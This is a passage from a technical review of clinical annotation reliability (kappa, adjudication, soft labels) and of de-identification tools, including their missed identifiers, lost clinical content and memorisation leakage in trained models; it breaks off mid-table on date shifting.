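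Doctors who have all the facts can also disagree about what counts as disease, as with the tiny lymph nodes that some labels in the chest CT data included. And some questions have several defensible answers. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether the options in 50 clinical cases promoted a given value, violated it or were neutral. Pairs of physicians agreed 59 percent of the time. In only 17 percent of the disagreements did one physician choose "promotes" and the other "violates". In the rest, one of them judged the option neutral. In *MedKIT* (2026), two clinicians scored 100 model answers. Their scores correlated at 0.76 on structured questions but 0.62 on open-ended recommendations, where more than one answer was reasonable.

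### Agreement beyond chance

As with the mostly normal X-ray reports, percent agreement flatters annotators when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians read 100 notes and say whether each one mentions a side effect. Both say yes to 10 notes and no to 75. Only the first says yes to 8, and only the second says yes to 7. They agree on 85 notes, so observed agreement is 0.85.

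The first clinician said yes to 18 of the 100 notes and the second to 17. If they had assigned those answers at random, both would have said yes to about 3 percent of the notes (0.18 × 0.17) and no to about 68 percent (0.82 × 0.83), so chance agreement is 0.71. Their observed agreement was 0.85, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

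With the same 15 disagreements, kappa changes greatly with how common the finding is:

| Finding | Both yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 43 | 42 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Less common | 10 | 75 | 85% | 71% | 0.48 |
| Rare | 1 | 84 | 85% | 84% | 0.04 |

Statisticians call the last result the kappa paradox. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, two clinicians rated the labels that language models had given to health questions. They chose the same score 83 to 87 percent of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because nearly every score was at the top of the scale.

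Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, describe an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to percent agreement. For the 100 notes above, it is about 0.79. But the low kappa for a rare finding partly reflects real disagreement. In the bottom row, the clinicians agree on 85 percent of all notes but on only 1 of the 16 that either of them marked yes. Those notes give a model almost nothing reliable from which to learn the finding.

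Kappa is less useful for comparing studies because its value depends on how common the finding is in each. Scales for interpreting kappa also differ, so a value of 0.48 is "moderate" on one widely used scale and "weak" on another.

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups by comparing every pair. If eleven doctors grade a patient and six choose B while five choose C, 25 of the 55 pairs agree, or 45 percent. Averaging this share over all patients gives the observed agreement. Chance agreement is calculated from how often the group used each grade. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of answers for every item and ignores the order of the grades, so a disagreement between A and B counts as much as one between A and E. Krippendorff's alpha can handle missing answers and give larger disagreements more weight.

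### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied how disagreement among clinicians affects models trained on their labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow graded the same 60 hourly snapshots of patients from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each snapshot contained six values: heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation, adrenaline and noradrenaline.

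The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

| Records | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Glasgow, 60 snapshots | 0.383 |
| Bern, all 2,600 records | 0.236 |
| Bern, last hour before discharge | 0.174 |
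| Bern, last hour before death | 0.267 |

Cohen's kappa for pairs of models in Bern averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Other types of model gave comparable results, so the disagreement came mainly from the labels. A hospital that bought one of these models would unknowingly be getting one consultant's grading habits. For example, the model trained on consultant 10's grades recognised the fewest patients who were about to leave, and the models trained on consultant 2's and consultant 4's grades recognised the most.

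The usual remedy for disagreement is to train on the majority grade. To test this, the researchers counted A as a prediction of discharge, E as a prediction of death, and B, C and D as wrong for every patient. The model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants had an F1 of only 0.254.

The researchers then measured how "learnable" each consultant's grades were. They trained a model on four fifths of the grades, checked how well it predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The F1 scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of only the consultants who scored above 0.7 had an F1 of 0.438 in Bern, better than almost all the single-consultant models. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that projects should check learnability before they seek a consensus.

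The evidence for this proposal is weak. F1, as calculated here, is the share of records the model got right, so answering A for every patient would have scored 0.50, higher than either vote. The full majority vote may also have done badly because voting favours the middle grades, which this test always counted as wrong. A second test, which averaged the predicted grades from five hourly readings for each of 1,064 patients, supports that explanation. The selective vote was again clearly better when only averages near the ends of the scale counted as predictions of discharge or death, but only slightly better when any average up to C counted as discharge and any from D upwards as death.

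Learnability also did not predict which consultants' models would do well in Bern. Its correlation with performance there was 0.51 in the main test, 0.64 in the strict version of the second test and −0.51 in the lenient version, though with eleven consultants these figures are imprecise. Sylolypavan and colleagues use them to argue that no "super expert" exists whose labels a project could adopt. They did not know which consultants were senior, so they used learnability as a stand-in. If learnability does not reliably identify the better labels, it is a doubtful way to choose annotators.

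Labels can be easy to learn and still be wrong. Someone who graded every patient C would score a perfect 1.0 for learnability. So would an annotator who always marked the first dose after "furosemide", although that gives the wrong discharge dose for Mr Hart. Consultants 2 and 8 both had highly learnable grades, but the models trained on those grades agreed with a kappa of only 0.27. Of the 60 patients, Consultant 2 graded 2 as C and 6 as E, while Consultant 8 graded 22 as C and 1 as E. They cannot both be right about how ill these patients were, unless both views are clinically reasonable, which Sylolypavan and colleagues think is possible.

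In the adverse-event study, a program learned the linguist's labels better than the physician's, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.69. But the linguist had not marked "haematologic toxicity", damage to the blood caused by a drug, as an adverse event, and later agreed that it was one. Choosing the annotator whose labels were easier to learn would have meant choosing the one with less medical knowledge. Measuring how well a program learns each annotator's labels can help find annotators who contradict themselves, but someone still has to check the labels against the patients' outcomes or another independent source.

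### Physicians grading model answers

Much of the newer evidence comes from physicians grading language models' answers. Physicians agree fairly well when the answers are short and can be compared with a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked model answers to 200 questions from German medical flashcards as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed 84 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less on whether a question was easy, medium or hard (Krippendorff's alpha 0.21).

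Longer answers are harder to grade. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations and grades each reply against criteria written by physicians. In the part of the data used to check this grading, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on whether a reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They judged criteria met 77 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65 percent agreement. By the formula above, kappa is a little under 0.4.

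In HealthBench's own comparison, physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the subject, and a model judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians at rates in the same range. GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels. Similarly, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that on MedHELM, a collection of 121 medical tasks, clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a panel of models agreed with the clinicians at 0.47. Borgohain and Mariathas think the models probably did better because they are more consistent rather than because they have better judgment.

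Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4 percent of the variation in the judgments and the criterion for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent includes real differences between good and bad replies as well as disagreement, because the calculation has no separate term for the reply. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so dropping annotators, which the Glasgow study suggests, would barely reduce disagreement here.

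Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. Where the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed in 13.4 percent. This rate may be low because the physicians were judging replies rather than choosing treatments, and they may agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently. Missing context explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so adding it would not remove most of the disagreements.

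Agreement also depends on the quality of the answers. Physicians tend to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree on those in between. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about model answers in Chinese. The groups agreed poorly on about 6 percent of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on 28 percent for two other models. Many of the difficult answers were plausible but omitted something important, such as when to seek emergency care.

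### Guidelines, double annotation and adjudication

Written guidelines are the obvious way to fix unclear instructions, and clinicians need them despite their medical training. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who looked for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports agreed barely more often than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.085).

Labeling guidelines have to be tested because their writers cannot foresee every case. Thornton and colleagues had clinicians use a draft guide to label 30 notes independently. The team compared the results, revised the guide and finished the first batch of 100 notes. Two more batches of 100 followed, and after each one the team calculated kappa, settled the disagreements and revised the guide again. The revisions added abbreviations, variant terms and earlier decisions on difficult cases.

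Even trivial labelling rules can affect a program's accuracy. In the adverse-event study, the annotators were inconsistent about whether a full stop belonged to the phrase before it. Removing this inconsistency raised the trained program's F1 from 0.73 to 0.79.

A guideline can also make annotators consistently wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer grading instructions made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. The same could happen with clinicians if they all learned the same mistake from a guideline.

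In double annotation, two people label every item without seeing each other's labels. This doubles the labelling work but exposes slips that a single annotator's labels cannot reveal. It does not catch items that both people miss, which is also a problem when annotators mark patients' identifiers.

Someone then has to adjudicate the differences. Philipp and colleagues gave most questions to two physicians and sent unresolved ones to a tenth physician, who worked alone. Of 18,000 answers, 2,770 had no majority at first, and the tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of them, about 14 percent of all the answers. This is a practical way to complete a data set, but a third opinion on a borderline answer is not necessarily better than the first two. Adjudication is more convincing when the adjudicator has more information, or when the annotators explain their reasons and one changes their mind,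 as the linguist did.

Adjudicated labels can also be harder to learn. In the adverse-event study, the program had an F1 of 0.73 on the labels that both annotators had agreed on, but 0.65 once the data included the disputes that the second physician had settled. The agreed set was easier to learn and to score well on because it left out many of the difficult cases, so the lower score does not show that the adjudicated labels were worse.

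### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how reliable each annotator is, even when nobody knows the correct answers.

The model has a table of error rates for each annotator, which gives the probability of each possible answer for each true category. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each annotator's error rates, then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

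Suppose one in five notes mentions a side effect. Dr A catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other notes. Drs B and C each catch 60 percent and wrongly flag 30 percent. If A says yes and the other two say no, a majority vote gives no. The model compares two products:

- Side effect present: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288
- Side effect absent: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196

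The probability of a side effect is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0196), or about 60 percent, so the model sides with Dr A.

Dawid and Skene's method can be badly overconfident when data are scarce. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, reanalysed the original example, in which five anaesthetists graded patients from 1 to 4. One patient had received grade 3 four times and grade 4 three times, counting repeat assessments by one of the doctors. The original method gave grade 4 a probability of 100 percent. Only one patient in the data had received grade 4 from everyone, so there was very little evidence of how reliably anyone used that grade. Zhao and colleagues' modified method gave grade 3 a probability of 73 percent.

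Both versions also assume that annotators make their errors independently. If most of the doctors share a mistaken habit, the model will treat their shared errors as correct labels and give a low reliability score to the doctor who is right. A reliability score also doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. *How to Get the Most out of Your Curation Effort* estimated the accuracy of eight people who labelled about 10,000 sentences in several ways, and found that the same person could be excellent at one task and terrible at another.

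### One label or the spread of opinions

A project can keep every clinician's vote instead of only the majority label. If six consultants give a patient grade B and five give grade C, the label becomes 55 percent B and 45 percent C. Training on this "soft" label pushes the model towards those probabilities, whereas training on the majority label pushes it towards complete confidence in B.

The argument for consensus is strongest when the disagreement has no medical meaning, as when an annotator misses a mention of "normal saline". A test also needs an answer key, and a hospital that uses a model to send alerts eventually needs a yes or a no. But keeping each clinician's vote preserves real uncertainty that a majority label hides. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that a majority label also makes a model that agreed with a minority of physicians look the same as one that was simply wrong.

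Experiments with soft labels outside medicine give mixed results. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated parts. Soft labels raised recall on the most disputed category from 0.608 to 0.706, though the training objective also changed. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), ordinary labels gave the best F1, while soft labels brought the model closer to the annotators' uncertainty. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which soft labels, or treating each annotator's answer as a separate training example, worked better than more complicated methods.

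Medical data sets often have too few annotators to measure how clinicians' opinions divide. In HealthBench, 94 percent of the cases had exactly two graders, so almost every disagreement becomes a label of 50 percent. If 80 percent of all physicians would say yes to a question, two randomly chosen physicians would disagree 32 percent of the time, and the resulting label would understate the majority by 30 percentage points.

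Projects should probably correct slips, clarify the instructions and supply missing information first, then use soft labels for disagreements that remain among several qualified people. Whichever label a project trains on, it should store each annotator's original answer, because developers cannot recover the individual answers from a consensus label.

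## Identifiers missed and clinical content lost in de-identification

Keeping every annotator's answer does not help with an item that no annotator marked. In de-identification, such an item may be a patient's name, which then stays in the shared text. The opposite mistake, removing words that identify nobody, can delete a drug or a test result.

### Two routes in US law

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives a hospital two ways to de-identify its records. The Department of Health and Human Services calls them Safe Harbor and Expert Determination in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*.

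Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, list them all:

- names
- places smaller than a state, such as streets, cities and postcodes
- dates linked to a person, except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone and fax numbers, and email, web and internet protocol addresses
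- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- serial numbers and other identifiers of vehicles and of devices
- finger or voice prints, and photographs
- anything else that could uniquely identify the person

In the invented note, de-identification has to remove "Daniel Hart", "3 March" and "8 March", but it can keep his age, the doses and "in one week". Most projects also remove the doctor's name.

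Expert Determination has no fixed list of identifiers to remove. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019), a qualified expert must determine that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. A hospital can therefore keep details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as exact dates, if the expert judges the risk low enough.

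### How programs find identifiers

Rule-based tools combine patterns with dictionaries. A pattern for a number followed by a month matches "3 March", and a list of first names matches "Daniel". These tools are fast and predictable, but a rule for "May" matches both the month and the name. Nobody can list every way that staff write a pager number, either.

A trained recogniser is a neural network that learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. It classifies each word partly by the words around it, so it can pick out "Lowell" after "Dr" even if no list contains that name.

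A general language model needs instructions but no notes with identifiers already marked. Some projects have the model return the whole note with placeholders in place of the identifiers, which risks other changes to the text. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, had a model return only a list of identifiers. Another program then searched the note for each one and ignored any it could not find, so the model could not add anything to the record.

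Large language models are much slower than trained recognisers. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small recognisers on 1,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and timed them on 100 others. All three reached a precision and recall of 0.99 and processed 1,528 to 2,446 words a second. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.97, and processed 10 words a second. At those speeds, the fastest recogniser would need about two days for the 331,794 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV-Note, and Llama would need more than a year. The recognisers had an advantage, though, because the researchers trained and tested them on notes from the same hospital.

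### Uneven results from one hospital to another

Trained recognisers often do worse on notes from sources they were not trained on. Burkin cites a test in which a recogniser trained on one public collection of notes found 39 percent of the names in nursing notes from intensive care, while dictionary tools found 97 percent.

Burkin then ran several tools on 1,307 of those nursing notes, which contained 889 identifiers, and on 494 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV-Note, which contained 29,023. The nursing notes already had surrogates, but the discharge summaries had only blanks, which Burkin filled with false names, dates and places. An identifier counted as found if a tool flagged any part of it.

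| Tool | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid (rules) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Philter (rules) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter (trained) | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |
| Burkin: patterns and language model | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
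| Burkin: the same plus a trained recogniser | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

The Stanford/Penn recogniser's recall fell 22 points between the two sets, to 74 percent, almost entirely because it missed names. Burkin's rules could not work out what 44 percent of MIMIC's blanks had replaced. Burkin checked 100 of these blanks, found that all had replaced names, and filled the whole 44 percent with made-up names. The recogniser found only 41 percent of these names but more than 99 percent of the other identifiers. Made-up names may be easier or harder to find than the real ones, so 74 percent is not a reliable estimate of recall on real discharge summaries.

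The comparison also favours some tools on the nursing notes. The developers of deid built it on those notes, and the version in the table uses lists of names and places taken from them. Burkin's language model was given worked examples covering identifiers missed in other notes from the same collection, while the competing tools ran without adjustment.

A model trained to recognise identifiers in one hospital's notes also learns that hospital's writing habits. Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, trained such a model on 4,470 Dutch notes from Antwerp University Hospital. It found 98.9 percent of the identifying text in other notes from the hospital but 87.0 percent in notes from a general practice. Putting different names into test notes made no significant difference, but changing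 the format of patients' names lowered recall by as much as 19.2 points.

Recognisers trained on one institution's notes are especially prone to missing hospital names in notes from elsewhere. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on Stanford notes and also tested it on an older public collection from elsewhere. On that collection, recall fell from 0.90 to 0.85 for doctors' names, from 0.88 to 0.79 for patients' names, and from 0.79 to 0.39 for hospital names.

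De-identification tools also leave some patients more exposed than others. Zambare and colleagues replaced the usual American identifiers with ones from other naming traditions, such as Mandarin and Hindi, and found that the tools did substantially worse. An overall recall figure hides this if most patients in the test set have common English names.

Burkin advises hospitals to measure recall on a sample of their own notes. This requires a reference set in which someone has marked every identifier, but annotators also miss some.

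### Identifiers that annotators and tools both missed

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, used 100 notes on 96 patients from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers and took their questions to an oncologist and regulatory staff. The annotators did not mark the notes independently, so there is no measure of how well they agreed.

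The researchers gave eight language models the same basic instructions, based on HIPAA's 18 types of identifiers, and compared the models with older tools. The table shows two of the models.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (average of five runs) | 95.8% | 88.1% | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% | 0.82 |
| Stanford TiDE (rules and a trained recogniser) | 75.9% | 80% | 0.779 |
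| OpenMed PII (trained recogniser) | 80.1% | 69.4% | 0.743 |
| Patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% | 0.72 |

TiDE normally also receives a list of each patient's real names and numbers, but the researchers withheld it so that every tool had the same input. On a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, whose identifiers were mostly ordinary names and dates, the best language model's lead shrank, with scores of 0.894 against 0.866.

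Dates made up 72 percent of the identifiers and names another 22 percent, so overall recall is a poor measure of how well a tool finds rarer ones. TiDE found only 48 percent of the telephone numbers and 16 percent of the identifiers classed as other unique codes. The language models were much better at both, but also had trouble with identifiers that only local staff would recognise.

Sonnet missed 211 identifiers in one run, and 61 of them were local. These were 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, 15 names of buildings or facilities, and 8 department or clinic codes. When the researchers told the model which kinds of local identifier to look for, it found 48 of the 61. It also removed more text that the reference did not mark, and average precision fell from 0.881 to 0.807. Examples of text to keep raised precision to 0.829, with a recall of 0.969.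 The researchers based these instructions on errors in the same 100 notes, so the gain could be smaller on new notes.

Measured against the original annotations, Sonnet still had its best F1 with the basic instructions. But the annotators had missed some identifiers. Across all the notes, the models flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked, including hospital abbreviations, operating room codes and building names. An expert reviewed 49 of these, covering 22 different terms, and judged all 49 to be real identifiers.

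The researchers then took the ten notes in which the models and the reference differed most and marked the 22 terms wherever they occurred. This added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Sonnet's recall on those ten notes changed as follows:

| Instructions | Reference | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Original | 0.972 |
| Basic | Corrected | 0.847 |
| Basic plus local identifiers | Corrected | 0.980 |
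| Basic plus local identifiers and examples of what to keep | Corrected | 0.981 |

With the basic instructions, Sonnet found about 1,488 of the 1,531 identifiers in the original reference and about 1,489 of the 1,758 in the corrected one, so it missed almost all of the 227 that the annotators had missed. Scoring against the original reference could not detect these misses.

Palacios and colleagues acknowledge that their selection biases these figures. They chose the ten notes for their large discrepancies, so these notes contain unusually many local identifiers, and 0.847 is not an estimate for all 100 notes. The correction covers only 22 terms and may have left other gaps. The candidates also came from the models' output, which favours the models. An identifier that the models and the annotators all overlooked would still be absent from the corrected reference. The review of 49 items also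 does not prove that the remaining 365 were identifiers.

Experts also disagree about whether a hospital's name is an identifier. In *Morpheus*, a test of a Greek de-identification tool, Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) say that Safe Harbor does not require its removal. Palacios and colleagues argue that it falls under the last item on Safe Harbor's list, because a hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child. They cite discharge data from Washington State that listed the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. Whether the hospital's name helps identify patients probably depends on the data set. In MIMIC, it reveals nothing new because the source of the records is public.

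Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements in which language models checked or voted on each other's work, and none had a better F1 than a single reading with good instructions. When a model reviewed its own findings in Burkin's tests, it wrongly rejected so many that recall fell by 24.6 points, while precision rose by only 3.3. Burkin got better results when the model checked a different tool's findings, as long as it could not reject place names.

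### What a model can reveal after training

Even a tool with high recall can leave identifiers in many notes. Burkin's discharge summaries averaged 59 identifiers each. A tool with a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, would remove every identifier from only about 55 percent of such notes. The Greek tool removed 96.6 percent of 7,937 identifiers, but 210 of the 500 notes still contained at least one. Most of the remaining identifiers were parts of a hospital's name or address, and no patient's full name, date of birth or hospital number was left.

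If developers train a language model on such notes, the model may memorise passages and reproduce them. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on notes with no identifiers removed. The 378,035 notes covered 26,948 patients from 192 US family practices. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV or an abortion.

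The researchers then gave the model facts about a patient and had it write a clinical note. The facts ranged from what an acquaintance might know to part of the patient's latest note. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the note disclosed a diagnosis. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis being tested.

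| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same plus the name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same plus some of the drugs | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| The same plus the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
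| The same plus the history of the complaint | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The large increase comes from adding the details of an appointment, which a receptionist, a relative or anyone who sees a reminder email might know. To check whether the model had memorised the patients' notes, the researchers repeated the test on similar patients whose notes were not in its training data. With only the information an acquaintance would have, the average AUC was the same for both groups. With the appointment details, it was 0.22 higher for the patients in the training data, so the model was using memorised information about them.

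When the model disclosed HIV, an abortion or bipolar disorder based on the appointment details, it was right at least 98 percent of the time. But about half the patients in each test had the diagnosis. In an ordinary clinic, where few patients have HIV, even a low rate of false alarms would make a disclosure of HIV less reliable.

The model also copied text directly. The researchers counted a token (a word or part of a word) as memorised if it was in a run of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's notes. On average, 4.8 percent of a generated note was memorised when the attacker knew only what an acquaintance would, and 85.6 percent when the attacker had part of the latest note. Given the appointment details alone, the model copied some text in 95.9 percent of generated notes. Those notes drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's past notes.

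Much of this memorised text was harmless. Including the appointment details, 36 percent of the memorised tokens came from templates, such as a standard line saying the patient has no chest pain or shortness of breath, and 45 percent of the copied passages appeared in other patients' notes. But doctors often copy text from one note to the next, and this repetition makes a model more likely to memorise it. Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5 percent appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

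Because these notes had not been de-identified, the study does not measure the risk that remains after de-identification. De-identification tools aim to remove the details that helped the attacker most. A surname left in one note would help an attacker much less than a name, birth date, doctor and location repeated throughout a patient's record, but the study did not test how much less. Training on the notes three times and choosing only patients with sensitive diagnoses probably increased the leakage. The researchers also tested the model without the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. That training could reduce copying or make the model more likely to answer an attacker's questions.

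Ronaghi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which researchers could not extract meaningful patient information from a much older type of model trained on MIMIC-III. They show that serious leakage is possible with a recent model and notes that have not been de-identified. No one has measured how much a few missed identifiers add to the risk.

### Clinical facts removed along with identifiers

A tool with low precision can still remove little clinical text, although the harm depends on which words it removes. Burkin's most thorough combination had a precision of 54 percent on the nursing notes but removed only 0.57 percent of the text that was not an identifier.

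Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tested de-identification tools on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and 204 Canadian referral letters to rheumatologists. For each tool, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 randomly chosen pieces of text that the tool had wrongly removed. They decided whether each removal changed clinically relevant information, including the patient's history and family or work situation. Physicians then rated the severity of each change.

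The last column below estimates the number of harmful removals per note. It is the share of harmful removals in the sample, multiplied by the tool's total number of wrong removals and divided by the number of notes. The estimate counts tokens, so a long drug name may count more than once.

| Notes | Tool | Harmful, out of 500 | High severity | Estimated harmful removals per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
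| MIMIC-III | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 14 |
| MIMIC-III | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 4 |
| MIMIC-III | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 13 |
| Referral letters | Deidentify, modified | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2 |

Llama probably deleted the least clinical information from the referral letters, because it made far fewer wrong removals than the other tools (2,404 against 18,485 and 29,609). It looks worst only when the samples of 500 are compared on their own. Many of the other tools' errors were probably harmless. The reference for these letters did not count the names of doctors and clinics as identifiers, so removing a doctor's name counted as an error even though no medical information was lost.

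On MIMIC-III, at least half of every tool's wrong removals were harmful, and physicians rated more than three quarters of the harmful ones as severe. ClinicalBERT did best on this dataset, but its developers had trained it on MIMIC, so it might lose more clinical content on other datasets.

Because reviewing removals by hand is slow, Aghakasiri and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sentence had kept its clinical information. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.78 on the letters but only 0.40 on MIMIC-III. When Zambare and colleagues used the same measure, almost every tool scored 0.98 or 0.99. The notes that Aghakasiri and colleagues checked by hand averaged 168 sentences, so at a score of 0.99, one or two sentences in each note would lose clinical information.

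Rorris and colleagues tested for lost information more directly. They had a language model write 500 fictional Greek discharge notes, marked 6,747 clinical items that the de-identification tool should leave unchanged, and found that it altered 190 of them.

| Clinical item | Tested | Altered | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms named after a person | 177 | 35 | 19.8% |
| Drug names | 1,849 | 108 | 5.8% |
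| Measurements | 649 | 15 | 2.3% |
| Laboratory values | 953 | 16 | 1.7% |
| Abbreviations | 554 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Procedures | 737 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Section headings | 835 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Diagnoses | 993 | 1 | 0.1% |
| All | 6,747 | 190 | 2.8% |

Drug names and terms named after people account for 143 of the 190 losses because they look like personal names. All the altered drug names were written in Latin letters within Greek text. This noise is systematic, and a training set for extracting drugs from these notes would lose items at twice the overall rate.

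Fictional notes are tidier than real ones, so the tool may do worse in a hospital. Still, the overall rate is close to one that Rorris and colleagues cite from an earlier study of a different tool. In that study, 0.8 percent of the marked clinical information coincided exactly with removed text, and another 1.8 percent overlapped with it.

### Unanswerable questions and false timelines

With MIMIC's underscores in place of identifiers, the invented note would begin "___, 71, was admitted on ___ with breathlessness". A reader could no longer tell from the text when the patient was admitted or how long he stayed, although the shifted dates in the tables still show the length of stay. A developer who generates questions from such notes has to leave out questions about these details or make "not stated in the note" the correct answer.

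Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) needed questions about 200 discharge summaries for *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*. The blanks left by de-identification in the MIMIC-IV notes limited what they could ask, so they used versions in which the blanks had been filled with invented details. Answers about those details match the filled-in notes but not what happened to the patients.

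Some blanks cover ordinary words. Aghakasiri and colleagues checked 2,000 cases in which a tool disagreed with the identifier tags in MIMIC-III. MIMIC's tags covered an ordinary word in 90 of them and missed a real identifier, always a single initial, in four. These were disputed cases, so the rates do not apply to MIMIC as a whole. A wrongly blanked dose is particularly harmful when an older dose remains, as in Mr Hart's note, because the older dose can then look like the answer to a question about the drug.

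Shifting dates, as the MIMIC team did in its tables, avoids most of the gaps because it keeps the intervals between dates. Posada and colleagues shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90. The Greek tool chooses a new shift for each document, which works for a single discharge note but can scramble the timeline of a record with several documents.

Suppose Mr Hart leaves hospital on 8 March and sees Dr Lowell on 15 March, when she lowers his dose to 60 mg. A program moves the discharge note forward by 40 days and the clinic letter by 10:

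| Event | Real date | Same shift of 40 days | Separate shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge on 80 mg | 8 March | 17 April | 17 April |
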